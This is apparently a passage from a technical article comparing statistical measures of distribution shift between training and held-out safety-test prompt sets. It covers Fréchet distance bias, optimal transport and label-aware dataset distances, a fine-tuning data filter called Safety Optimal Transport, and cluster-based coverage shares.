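A tail near the centre of the training cloud has little effect on the Fréchet distance. If the training prompts form several separate clusters, a new topic can lie in the gap between them with Δ close to zero. The held-out centre then hardly moves, and the spread changes only to the extent that the novel prompts are more or less varied than the training prompts.

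Reporting the two terms separately helps distinguish the mixed set from the shifted set. The mixed set has 0.04 from the centre and 0.107 from the spread, while the shifted set has 0.147 from the centre and nothing from the spread. But if every prompt in a set moved by 0.2 and also ended up a third further from the centre, that set would have the same values for both terms as the mixed set without having a distinct tail. As *CADMA* (2026) points out for image generators, a single FID score doesn't show whether a model's images are unrealistic, too alike, or both.

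### Sets with the same mean and covariance

The Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance of each set's fitted Gaussian. Suppose that, along one axis, half of the training prompts are at −1 and half at +1, while an eighth of the held-out prompts are at −2, an eighth at +2, and the rest at 0. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is zero, even though every held-out prompt is one standard deviation from the nearest training prompt.

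In an example from *FLD+* (2024), a mixture of four Gaussians also has a distance of zero from a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance. More generally, *What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026) proves that every distribution with a finite, non-zero covariance shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution.

Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings matched those of a set of real photographs. The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID from the photographs was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a second set of 512 real photographs. Larger samples don't solve this problem. In another test, Chen compared real image embeddings with an artificial two-cluster distribution that had the same mean and covariance. With 25,000 samples per set, the artificial data had an FID of 2.00 and a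 second real sample had an FID of 1.99.

In the mixed set, the population distance is zero only if the novel prompts have the same mean and covariance as the training prompts. This should rarely happen by accident, and nobody is likely to build a safety test to match the training set's covariance. The distance is more likely to miss only part of the difference, such as when a new topic falls between two old ones.

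When a difference does change the covariance, the distance can detect it well. Hao Chen removed two of the ten classes from one of two samples of 200 images, with embeddings reduced to 128 dimensions. A permutation test on FID detected the change 93% of the time, compared with 88% for an MMD with a cubic kernel. Because the distance is symmetric, the result also applies to a held-out set with about a fifth of its items in classes that the training set lacks. That fifth is four times the tail share of the mixed set, and the items were images, so the detection rate may be quite different for prompts.

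### Sampling error with 500 prompts

The usual estimate puts the sample means and covariances directly into the formula. Many popular text encoders produce 768 numbers per prompt, so a covariance matrix has 768 rows and columns. With 500 held-out prompts, its rank (the number of independent directions in which it records any variation) is at most 499. The Gaussian fitted to those prompts therefore has no variance in at least 269 directions. The 5,000 training prompts are enough to show variation in all 768, so the formula counts the missing variance as a difference between the sets. *MIND* (2026) describes the same problem for images, where the covariance is rank-deficient unless the sample is larger than 2,048.

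Even without rank deficiency, the estimate is biased upwards when the two sources are the same. The true distance is then zero and an estimate can't be negative, so any sampling error pushes the average above zero.

The bias is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The table assumes 500 held-out prompts from the same source as the training set, and a training set so large that its mean and covariance have no sampling error.

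| Dimensions | Average estimate (true value 0) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 8.8 | 0.13 |
| 768 | about 410 | about 0.6 |

The tail in the earlier example adds a true distance of 0.147 in each case. With 20 dimensions, the sampling baseline is larger than this, but it is stable enough that the tail shows up as an excess over it. With 768 dimensions, the tail's contribution is about a quarter of one standard deviation and would be indistinguishable from noise. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the bias smaller than in a round cloud, but they still probably vary in far more than 20 directions.

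Measured baselines for images are also large. Using all 2,048 Inception dimensions, Hao Chen found an FID of 121.0 between two samples of 200 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The FID fell to 24.3 with 2,000 photographs per sample and to 1.99 with 25,000. At 200 images, an image generator's output had an FID of 130.8 from the real photographs, so even a perfect generator would have had an FID nearly as high.

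In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared CIFAR-10's training and test images and still got a Fréchet distance of about 8.1 with 10,000 images. They also constructed two artificial 2,048-dimensional distributions whose true distances from a reference were 1123.0 and 1114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 trials. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would have made a researcher more confident in the wrong answer. With 100,000 samples, the order was right in every trial.

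The same paper uses a mixture like the one behind the mixed set to prove that no estimator of this distance can be unbiased for all distributions. The expected value of any estimator based on n samples is a polynomial in the tail share ε, of degree at most n. The true distance contains the mixture's standard deviation, which is the square root of a quadratic in ε and generally not a polynomial, so the two can't agree at every ε. The squared MMD is a quadratic in ε, so this obstacle doesn't arise and an unbiased estimator exists.

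### Remedies for the bias

Reducing the number of dimensions is the most effective way to compensate for a small prompt set. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation. Hao Chen found that, with 2,500 real images per sample, cutting the dimensions from 2,048 to 128 reduced the baseline from 19.5 to 2.5.

PCA can discard the novel tail. Fitting it to the training set keeps the directions where the training prompts vary most and drops those where they vary little, which are the directions where the Fréchet distance is most sensitive to novelty. Fitting it to all 5,500 prompts together is only slightly better, because the 25 novel prompts are less than half a percent of the data. In a direction where nothing else varies, a tail at Δ = 4 adds only 0.07 to the pooled variance, compared with 0.76 when PCA is fitted to the held-out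 set alone. Fitting to the held-out set is therefore better for finding a tail, provided that any permutation test refits the PCA after each shuffle. Otherwise the directions are fitted to the real split but not to the shuffled ones, and the test gives too many false positives.

Equal sample sizes make comparisons fairer but do not remove the bias. Kour and colleagues found that most of the measures they tested needed about 1,000 sentences per collection to come close to their values at 3,000. The Fréchet distance came out too high when the two collections had very different sizes. A developer comparing several held-out sets with the same training set should therefore cut the held-out sets to the same size. Cutting the training set from 5,000 prompts to 500 would only add sampling error.

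Even when sets are the same size, the bias differs between sources. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) found that FID is nearly linear in 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, but that the slope varies greatly between generators. Two generators with the same architecture changed places in the ranking as N changed. A source with less variety tends to have less bias, so a repetitive held-out set can look closer to the training set than a varied one does. Bińkowski and colleagues prove, for a one-dimensional case, that a source slightly narrower than the reference gets a lower average estimate than a source identical to the reference.

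Chong and Forsyth's own remedy is to extrapolate along that line:

1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Compute FID on 15 random subsets of different sizes, none smaller than 5,000.
3. Fit a straight line to the results against 1/N.
4. Read off the value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample.

They checked the method by predicting FID at 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were accurate. A test of 500 prompts is far too small for the same procedure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for Gaussian data with one distribution known, the worst-case bias of the ordinary estimate grows as d²/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the sample size. After extrapolation, the remaining bias grows as d³/n², which is an improvement only when n is well above d. With d = 768 and n = 500, the two expressions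 are about 1,180 and 1,812, so, constants aside, extrapolation offers no advantage here. Reducing the embeddings to 20 dimensions lowers these values to 0.8 and 0.03, so extrapolation could then work well.

Chen, Li and colleagues also introduce estimators that correct more of the bias. In their image tests, one needed only 10,000 samples to match the accuracy of Chong and Forsyth's method at 50,000. The method with the strongest guarantee starts with a pilot sample whose size is proportional to the number of dimensions, so it too would probably need more than 500 prompts in 768 dimensions.

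Subtracting the sampling baseline is simpler. The analyst draws 500 training prompts at random, measures their distance from the other 4,500, repeats this many times, and subtracts the average from the held-out set's distance. If the held-out set comes from the same source, the result is close to zero on average. For any other set, the correction is approximate because the bias depends on how varied that set is. The repeated draws show how much the baseline fluctuates, and an excess within that range is not evidence of a difference. In the 20-dimension example, subtraction would leave about 0.15, several times the baseline's standard deviation of 0.02, but in 768 dimensions it would leave mostly noise.

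Some researchers have replaced the Fréchet distance with MMD. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance, a squared MMD with a cubic kernel, which was already close to zero with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from each source. The cubic kernel also compares skewness, but Hao Chen notes that it misses any difference that leaves the first three moments unchanged. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses a Gaussian kernel and so doesn't have this limitation. According to *M3-Score* (2026), they showed that FID can contradict human judges, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. But CMMD also replaces Inception with CLIP, as *TRIG* (2026) points out, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the distance itself.

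If a developer looking for a small novel tail switches from the Fréchet distance to MMD, the unbiased estimate removes the large baseline, but the tail's contribution falls as ε² in every direction. Under the Fréchet distance, it falls only as ε in the flat directions.

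## Optimal transport distances, with and without labels

The Fréchet formula measures the distance between two fitted Gaussians under the best pairing of their points. An optimal transport distance uses the best pairing between the prompts themselves, so it doesn't depend on a Gaussian fit. The calculation also lists which prompts it paired and how far apart they are, and this list is often more useful to a safety tester than the overall distance.

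### Transport plans

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes optimal transport as a way to compare distributions by asking how mass should move. Give each of the n held-out prompts a mass of 1/n and each of the m training prompts a mass of 1/m, so that each set has a total mass of 1. A transport plan is a table of amounts Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from held-out prompt i to training prompt j. The plan has to move all of the held-out mass and fill every training prompt exactly:

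Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = 1/n for every i, and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = 1/m for every j

If Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from i to j, the plan's total cost is Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ. The optimal transport distance is the lowest total cost of any plan.

The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p of 1 or more, uses the distance between embeddings raised to the power p as the cost, then takes the p-th root of the total:

W_p(P, Q) = (min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − xⱼ‖ᵖ)^(1/p)

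W₁ is also called the earth mover's distance. W₂ between two Gaussians is the Fréchet distance. For prompts, a common cost function is cosine distance, 1 − cos(x, y), which is half the squared Euclidean distance when embeddings have length 1.

Take three held-out prompts and three training prompts, with these invented costs:

| Held-out prompt | Training: phishing email | Training: fake invoice | Training: picking a lock |
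|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing text message | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bypassing a door lock | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Opening a safe | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains that when two sets are the same size and all prompts have equal mass, some one-to-one matching is always optimal. Of the six possible matchings here, the one with the lowest average distance (0.30) pairs the text message with the email (0.1), the door question with the lock prompt (0.1) and the safe question with the invoice prompt (0.7). The safe question is much closer to the lock prompt than to the invoice prompt, but the door question is already matched with the lock prompt, and swapping the two questions' matches would raise the average to 0.37.

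With 500 held-out prompts and 5,000 training prompts, each held-out prompt has ten times the mass of a training prompt. The plan can therefore match each held-out prompt with exactly ten training prompts, and the held-out prompt's transport distance is its average distance from those ten.

### The cost of a 5% tail

W₁ has a second definition, which Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, use to explain why it is easier to analyse than the other Wasserstein distances. It is the largest gap between a function's mean over P and its mean over Q, among all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For the mixed set's distribution Q = (1 − ε)P + εN, the gap for any such function f is

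mean of f over P − mean of f over Q = ε × (mean of f over P − mean of f over N)

Taking the largest gap on each side gives

W₁(P, Q) = ε · W₁(P, N)

The unsquared MMD scales in the same way, but W₁ has no fixed upper bound. Software usually returns W₁ unsquared, so a 1% tail has a fifth of the effect of a 5% tail.

If every prompt moves by the same vector, W₁ equals the length of that vector. A shift of 0.2 in every prompt therefore gives a W₁ of 0.2, the same value as a 5% tail four units away (0.05 × 4).

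A higher order p gives more weight to long moves. *Statistical optimal transport* shows this with two-point distributions, where W_p is the distance between the points times the p-th root of the difference in shares. If 5% of the mass has to move a distance of 1, W₁ is 0.05 and W₂ is 0.22.

In a continuous cloud, a tail raises W₂ less, because many short moves can replace a few long ones. For the one-dimensional example in the Fréchet section, with Δ = 4 and variance 1, the squared W₂ is about 0.24, whereas moving the novel 5% directly would give 0.05 × 4² = 0.8. The Fréchet distance was 0.147, and it can never exceed the squared W₂ between the actual distributions.

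### Costs for individual prompts

Suppose that in the mixed set, the 475 familiar prompts each cost 0.20 and the 25 novel prompts each cost 0.80. The distance is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23

A shifted set in which every prompt costs 0.23 has the same distance. Most of the 0.23 is sampling baseline in both cases.

A histogram of per-prompt costs distinguishes the two sets, showing a large group at 0.20 and a small one at 0.80 for the mixed set, but a single group at 0.23 for the shifted set. Real costs vary within each group, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to choose it is to transport 500 random training prompts onto the other 4,500 and find the cost that only 1% of them exceed. About five prompts in an ordinary held-out set would exceed that threshold, compared with about 30 in the mixed set if all the novel prompts do.

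These costs can mislead when the cost function uses squared distances. Suppose two held-out prompts lie at 1 and 2 on a line, and two training prompts lie at 0 and 1. One plan leaves the prompt at 1 in place and moves the other from 2 to 0. Another moves each prompt by one unit. Both plans total 2 with plain distances, but with squared distances the totals are 4 and 2, so the second plan is optimal and makes one novel prompt look like two slightly shifted ones. Cosine distance can have the same effect. The problem is smallest when the novel prompts lie in a direction where the training prompts hardly vary, because no intermediate prompts can then share the movement.

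### Sampling error and faster approximations

The plain estimate converges very slowly in high dimensions. Weed and Bach review a 1968 result that, for distributions with a density in d dimensions, the expected W₁ between a sample of size n and its source shrinks only as n^(−1/d). If embeddings varied in 20 directions, halving this error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many prompts. If they varied in all 768 dimensions, doubling the number of prompts would reduce the error by less than 0.1%.

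Weed and Bach also prove that the convergence rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be far below the length of the vectors. The estimate can converge much faster on tightly clustered data while the sample is small. They also show that the estimate stays close to its average from sample to sample, so an analyst can subtract the sampling baseline, as with the Fréchet distance.

Computing the exact distance takes time roughly proportional to n³ log n, where n is the size of the larger set, according to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025). A 500 by 5,000 cost matrix is manageable, but comparing two sets the size of WildJailbreak would require a matrix with nearly 70 billion entries.

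Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier to solve by penalising, with strength η, plans that differ from an even spread of each prompt's mass over the whole training set. The Sinkhorn algorithm then solves the penalised problem.

1. Replace each cost Cᵢⱼ with exp(−Cᵢⱼ/η), so that cheap moves get large entries.
2. Rescale each row so that it sums to 1/n.
3. Rescale each column so that it sums to 1/m, which slightly disturbs the rows.
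4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are correct.

A large η makes the algorithm faster but blurs the transport plan, so each prompt's cost approaches its average distance from the entire training set. This weakens the contrast between novel and familiar prompts. The regularised distance from a set to itself is also above zero. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) describes the usual correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, which takes the regularised distance between the two sets and subtracts half of each set's regularised distance to itself. When the cost is plain distance and η is very large, this divergence becomes half the squared energy distance, in which a tail's contribution scales with ε². Raising η to save time can therefore remove much of W₁'s sensitivity to small tails.

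The sliced Wasserstein distance is even faster to compute. In one dimension, sorting both sets and pairing them in order always gives the optimal plan, so no search is needed. The sliced version projects every embedding onto many random directions, computes the one-dimensional distance along each, and averages the pth powers of those distances. Its sampling error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies this property for data that arrive as a random process. Researchers have used the sliced distance to compare public safety benchmarks.

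In high dimensions, however, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the direction of the tail. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, show that when the coordinates are only weakly dependent, projections look roughly Gaussian and the squared sliced distance of order 2 is approximately

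(1/d) × [‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + (s_P − s_Q)²]

where s is the root-mean-square distance of a set's embeddings from their centre. The formula keeps the centre and one overall measure of spread, which is less than the Fréchet distance keeps.

Suppose the average cosine similarity is 0.5 within the training prompts, 0.5 within the novel prompts and 0.25 between the two groups. A 5% tail then makes the bracket about 0.0015, and a 1% tail makes it about 0.00006, which is 25 times smaller. Moving every prompt by 0.04 would have the same effect as the 5% tail. Strongly clustered embeddings may break the weak-dependence condition, and some directions would then reveal more. Nadjahi and colleagues mention variants that search for the most informative directions, though that search is difficult. Slicing also pairs the prompts differently for each direction, so there is no single transport plan to inspect.

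### The balance constraint

Because every training prompt must receive its share of the test mass, the transport distance also rises when the test set lacks a training topic. In the earlier copyright example, copyright prompts make up a tenth of the training set but none of the test set, so a tenth of the test mass has to move to them. If that mass moves a distance of 0.80 and the rest moves 0.20, the transport distance is 0.26. This is more than for the mixed set, even though every test prompt is of a kind found in the training set.

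A difference in proportions alone can cause this. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that when a distribution has two separated groups, any excess mass in one group has to move at least the distance between them. If the training set is half fraud and half weapons, and the test set is 60% fraud, a tenth of the mass has to move from fraud to weapons. The prompts in that tenth get high transport costs even though they are familiar, like the question about the safe.

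An analyst who cares only about unfamiliar test prompts can drop the requirement to fill the training side. Each held-out prompt is then free to send all its mass to the cheapest destination, and the distance becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ Cᵢⱼ

This is the average distance from a held-out prompt to its nearest training prompt. In the three-prompt example it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.13, down from 0.30. Missing copyright prompts no longer add to the distance, and the calculation doesn't need a transport plan. Dropping the requirement on the held-out side instead gives the average distance from a training prompt to its nearest held-out prompt, which shows how much of the training set the held-out prompts leave unchecked.

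The average still can't distinguish a mixed set from a shifted one, but the list of nearest distances can, and counting the distances beyond a chosen radius measures coverage. In the nearest-neighbour version, a single stray training prompt among the 25 novel ones can make them all appear familiar, because they can all be matched to it. The balanced plan avoids this because that prompt can take only a tenth of one held-out prompt's mass, so almost all of the novel prompts' mass still has to travel farther.

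### Partial and unbalanced transport

Partial transport moves only a chosen share s of the mass, and the optimal plan selects that mass to minimize the total cost. With s = 0.95, it can leave the 25 novel prompts unmatched, along with 5% of the training mass. The average cost of the mass that moves then falls from 0.23 to 0.20, or a little lower if the remaining prompts get closer matches. For the shifted set it stays near 0.23, because the distance doesn't come from a small group of prompts. Since the tail share is unknown in practice, the analyst would repeat the calculation for several values of s and look for a sharp fall in cost.

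Unbalanced transport replaces the exact requirements with penalties. In the simplest form, each unit of mass left unmoved adds a fixed penalty, and the plan drops any move that would add more to the total than that penalty. Other penalties make this cut-off gradual. The fixed penalty limits how much a very strange prompt can add to the total, but the amount of mass left unmoved still gives an estimate of the tail share.

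The table compares three sets, with a penalty of 0.50 in the last two columns. The assumed distance to the nearest training prompt is 0.15 for familiar prompts, 0.75 for novel ones and 0.18 for shifted ones.

| Held-out set | Balanced distance | Average nearest distance | Share left unmoved | Average cost of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.23 | 0.18 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Shifted | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0% | 0.23 |
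| Familiar, without copyright | 0.26 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.20 |

The share of prompts left unmoved separates the mixed set from the shifted one, but it is also above zero for the set without copyright prompts. To tell what kind of mismatch it reflects, the analyst has to read the unmoved test and training prompts. For the mixed set, the unmoved test prompts are the unusual ones. For the set without copyright prompts, they are ordinary, and the unmoved training prompts are all about copyright. The share also depends on the penalty for leaving prompts unmoved. At a penalty of 0.90 the plan would move everything in all three sets, and at 0.22 it would leave the whole shifted set unmoved.

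### Adding labels to the distance

Prompts often come with labels, such as a harm category or a note that the model should refuse. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi designed the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) to compare labelled datasets, mainly to predict which one would be the best preparation for a new task. Two datasets may use different labels, so the method represents each label by the distribution of its own examples. In the squared form that *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) gives, the cost of matching prompt x with label a to prompt x′ with label b is

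‖x − x′‖² + W₂²(α_a, α_b)

where α_a is the distribution of prompts labelled a in the first set, and α_b is the distribution of prompts labelled b in the second. The analyst computes the distance between every label in one set and every label in the other, adds it to the distance between the prompts, and solves one large transport problem with the combined costs. A category named "fraud" can therefore match one named "scams" if their prompts are similar.

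Alvarez-Melis and Fusi put the worst-case complexity of computing the exact label distances at n⁵ log n, so they recommend fitting a Gaussian to each label's examples and using the Fréchet formula. They prove that this never overestimates the result when each label's mean and covariance are exact. With few prompts per category, however, the covariance estimates have the sampling problems described in the previous section, which affect the distance between every pair of labels.

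Suppose the labels are harm categories. If the 25 novel prompts have their own category, far from every training category, the label term raises their transport costs further and makes them stand out more. If the prompts are instead novel in form, such as elaborate role-play about familiar crimes, they share categories with familiar prompts. They then slightly change the distribution of each shared category, and the label term adds that change to the transport cost of every prompt in the category, including the familiar ones.

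OTDD's label term adds little if the "refuse" and "comply" prompts overlap in the embedding space, because OTDD computes the distance between the two labels from the same embeddings. Such overlap is likely in sets such as WildJailbreak, which pairs harmful requests with harmless prompts that are meant to look like them. Labels would help most on these sets, since without them a harmful test prompt can closely match a harmless training prompt with similar wording. An analyst who knows that the labels are opposites could instead add a fixed penalty for mismatched labels. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi allow for this kind of prior knowledge but designed their method for cases where none is available.

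Labels make no real difference when each set has only one, such as "refuse" for every prompt. The label term is then W₂²(P, Q) for every possible pair, so it can't affect the choice of plan, and

OTDD² = W₂²(P, Q) + W₂²(P, Q) = 2W₂²(P, Q)

The dataset distance is √2 times the plain distance. If the costs in the running example are squared distances, the constant adds 0.23 to each. Familiar prompts go from 0.20 to 0.43 and novel ones from 0.80 to 1.03, so the gap between them stays the same but their ratio shrinks. For a test made entirely of requests to refuse, OTDD therefore adds information only if the prompts are divided by harm category or in some other way.

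### Evidence on the dataset distance

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested the distance on seven text-classification tasks covering news, encyclopedia entries, reviews and questions. They embedded the sentences with BERT, fine-tuned a BERT model on one task, then fine-tuned it again on another with 100 examples per class. The earlier training tended to help more when the two datasets were closer, but in many cases it made performance much worse.

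Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, introduced s-OTDD, a sliced version of OTDD. It projects each prompt onto a random direction and represents the prompt's label by a few moments (averages of powers) of that label's projected examples. A random weighted sum of the projection and the moments gives one number per prompt, and the transport distance between the two sets of numbers can then be computed by sorting. The running time doesn't depend on the number of labels. In tests on images, the competing methods ran out of memory at around 30,000 examples, while s-OTDD handled the full datasets.

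On the same kind of text tasks, the exact distance and the sliced version both had a correlation of 0.48 with the loss in accuracy from transfer, and the sliced version took about a tenth of the time. Distance therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation in that loss across pairs of datasets, which is useful for choosing between many candidates but weak for predicting a single result. The tasks also differed entirely in topic and labels, so the experiments don't show how well either distance detects a small novel part of a dataset.

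### Safety Optimal Transport

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) applies optimal transport to safety data directly. Fine-tuning a safe model on a customer's data can erode its refusals, especially if the data contain some harmful examples. The method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), gives each fine-tuning sample a weight and adjusts the weights to minimise

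(1 − λ) · OT(weighted samples, safe set) − λ · OT(weighted samples, harmful set)

The first term pulls the weighted data towards 50 trusted samples from the customer's task. The second pushes it away from 5,000 samples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful and harmless exchanges. In the main experiments λ is 0.5. SOT measures the distance between samples as the cosine distance between last-layer representations of the prompt and response together, taken from the model before it is fine-tuned. After 250 rounds of adjustment with the Sinkhorn algorithm, SOT keeps the 80% of samples with the highest weights and fine-tunes the model on them, with some extra emphasis on the highest-ranked.

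The researchers mixed 10% harmful samples into fine-tuning sets of 5,000, then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful prompts. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on four different tasks.

| Fine-tuning task | All samples | Random 80% | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (SlimOrca) | 42.6% | 36.0% | 19.7% |
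| News classification (AGNews) | 29.1% | 23.9% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics (MetaMathQA) | 37.1% | 39.9% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.3% | 48.2% | 7.4% |

Task performance stayed about the same or improved slightly, except that news-classification accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.9%. Across these tasks and three other models, SOT had the lowest harmful rate or tied for it, though sometimes by a negligible margin. On GSM8K, a method that filters out low-quality samples had a harmful rate of 7.5%.

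The fine-tuning data resemble the mixed set with a tail share of 0.1, and filtering by SOT's sample weights caught nearly all of the harmful tail while removing only a small share of the data. This is good evidence that transport can locate a minority of prompts that would be missed by looking only at the total distance. SOT uses the change in total distance when one sample gains or loses weight, rather than judging the dataset by the total itself.

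The choice of safe reference set mattered. When the researchers replaced the 50 task samples with general safe samples from BeaverTails, the harmful rate on SlimOrca rose to 54.3%, worse than with no filtering. This is probably because the representations capture topic and style as well as safety. BeaverTails' safe samples include careful answers to risky questions, which may be closer to the harmful samples than to ordinary instructions. Replacing the harmful reference set with a different harmful set made almost no difference, giving a rate of 19.4%.

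The value of the push is less certain. On SlimOrca, the rate was 22.4% with the pull alone, 44.1% with the push alone, and 19.7% with both. The difference between 22.4% and 19.7% could be chance, because each rate has a sampling error of more than one percentage point with 1,000 test prompts, and the table's random selections changed the rate by up to eight points in either direction.

SOT also had the advantage of 5,000 examples of harmful content to compare with, and both the harmful samples in the fine-tuning data and the final test prompts came from the same red-teaming collection. The paper acknowledges that new kinds of attack would require new reference data. A tester looking for prompts unlike anything in training has no such examples and can only measure how far a prompt lies from the training data.

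## Share of the held-out set that training does not reach

To compute the unoccupied share, an analyst sorts the held-out prompts into clusters and counts the clusters that contain too few training prompts. Because the measure counts clusters instead of averaging distances, 25 prompts far from the training data affect it quite differently from 500 prompts that have each moved a little. But the analyst has to choose the number of clusters, a radius and a minimum count, and a poor choice can hide prompts that are unlike the training data or make familiar prompts look new.

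### The procedure

1. Embed the training and held-out prompts with the same encoder.
2. Sort the held-out prompts alone into K clusters, for example with k-means.
3. Find the cluster centre nearest to each training prompt. If it lies within a radius r, assign the prompt to that cluster. Otherwise leave the prompt out.
4. Count the training prompts in each cluster.
5. Call a cluster unoccupied if its count is below a minimum c.

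Let nⱼ be the number of held-out prompts in cluster j, tⱼ the number of training prompts assigned to it, and n the size of the held-out set. The unoccupied share by cluster is

U_cluster = (1/K) Σⱼ 1[tⱼ < c]

and the share weighted by prompt is

U_prompt = (1/n) Σⱼ nⱼ · 1[tⱼ < c]

where 1[tⱼ < c] equals 1 if cluster j is unoccupied and 0 if it isn't.

The radius and the minimum count both have precedents in research on data coverage. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) explain in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* that a point lacks coverage when too few data points lie within a fixed radius of it.

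Clustering the held-out prompts alone keeps both shares one-directional. (MAUVE, a measure for comparing machine-written and human text, clusters both collections together.)

### The mixed set with different numbers of clusters

If no training prompt lies near the 25 novel prompts and the training set easily reaches every familiar cluster, the two shares depend on how k-means groups the novel prompts.

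| Clustering of the mixed set | Share by cluster | Share by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 clusters, novel prompts join a familiar one | 0% | 0% |
| 20 clusters, novel prompts form one | 5% | 5% |
| 50 clusters, novel prompts form 15 | 30% | 5% |

The share by prompt equals the true tail share whenever no cluster mixes novel and familiar prompts. The share by cluster also depends on how varied the novel prompts are. In the last row, they are so varied that most of their clusters hold only one or two prompts. Someone who saw only the 30% share by cluster might think nearly a third of the test was new. Reporting both shares helps because a large share by cluster with a small share by prompt suggests a few novel prompts of many different kinds.

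K-means has no special tendency to isolate novel prompts. It places centres so as to make the total squared distance from prompts to their centres small. Separating groups of n₁ and n₂ prompts whose centres are D apart lowers that total by

n₁n₂D² / (n₁ + n₂)

Separating the 25 novel prompts from 75 familiar ones reduces the total squared distance to cluster centres by 18.75D², where D is the distance between the two groups' centres. Splitting a familiar cluster of 100 into equal halves whose centres are d apart reduces it by 25d². If only one more centre is available, using it for the novel prompts gives the larger reduction only when D is more than about 1.15 times d. With five novel prompts among 95 familiar ones, the reduction would be just 4.75D², and D would have to be more than about 2.3 times d. A small group of novel prompts therefore gets its own cluster only if K is large or the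 group is far from the familiar prompts.

At the maximum K of 500, every held-out prompt is its own cluster, so both shares equal the fraction of held-out prompts with fewer than c training prompts within the radius. This removes the need to choose K, but the analyst no longer learns which unfamiliar prompts belong together.

### Choosing the radius and the minimum count

Without a radius, every training prompt would count towards some cluster, however far away it was. Suppose the familiar prompts form one cluster centred at 0 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, and the novel prompts form another centred at 6. The boundary between the clusters is at 3. About 7 of the 5,000 training prompts lie beyond it, which is enough for the novel cluster to count as occupied if the minimum count is 5, and the unoccupied share falls to 0%. With a radius of 2, only training prompts beyond 4 would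 count towards the novel cluster, and the expected number is about 0.2.

The radius also determines whether the measure can distinguish the mixed set from the shifted set. The transport example assumed that the nearest training prompt is 0.15 from familiar prompts, 0.75 from novel ones and 0.18 from shifted ones. Under these assumptions, with each held-out prompt as its own cluster and a minimum count of 1, the unoccupied shares are as follows.

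| Radius | Mixed set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |

Any radius between 0.18 and 0.75 gives the right answer for both sets. Nobody knows these limits in advance, so it is best to plot the share against the radius. The mixed set's curve has a long flat stretch at 5%, while the shifted set's curve drops from 100% to 0% in one step. Real distances vary within each group, so real curves would be smoother. A single radius also doesn't show how novel the prompts are, because at a radius of 0.30, a prompt 0.31 away counts the same as one 0.75 away.

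One way to choose the radius is to hold back 500 training prompts, cluster them, and find the smallest radius at which the other 4,500 occupy nearly every cluster. Using the spread of each held-out cluster as the radius is riskier, because near-copies, which are common in AdvBench, form very tight clusters. The radius may then be too small to include any training prompt, even if the training set contains the same request in other words.

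In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the cluster-based method of *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). If an image generator produces many similar images, they may form clusters that contain no real images, and the method then underrates their realism.

A cluster that mixes familiar and novel prompts can make the share too high, the opposite of the error behind the 0% in the first table. The cluster's centre may lie in the empty space between the two groups, with no training prompts inside the radius. If the cluster held 75 familiar prompts and 25 novel ones, all 100 would then count as unreached, and the share would be 20%. Measuring from a training prompt to the nearest held-out prompt in the cluster, instead of to the cluster's centre, avoids this error.

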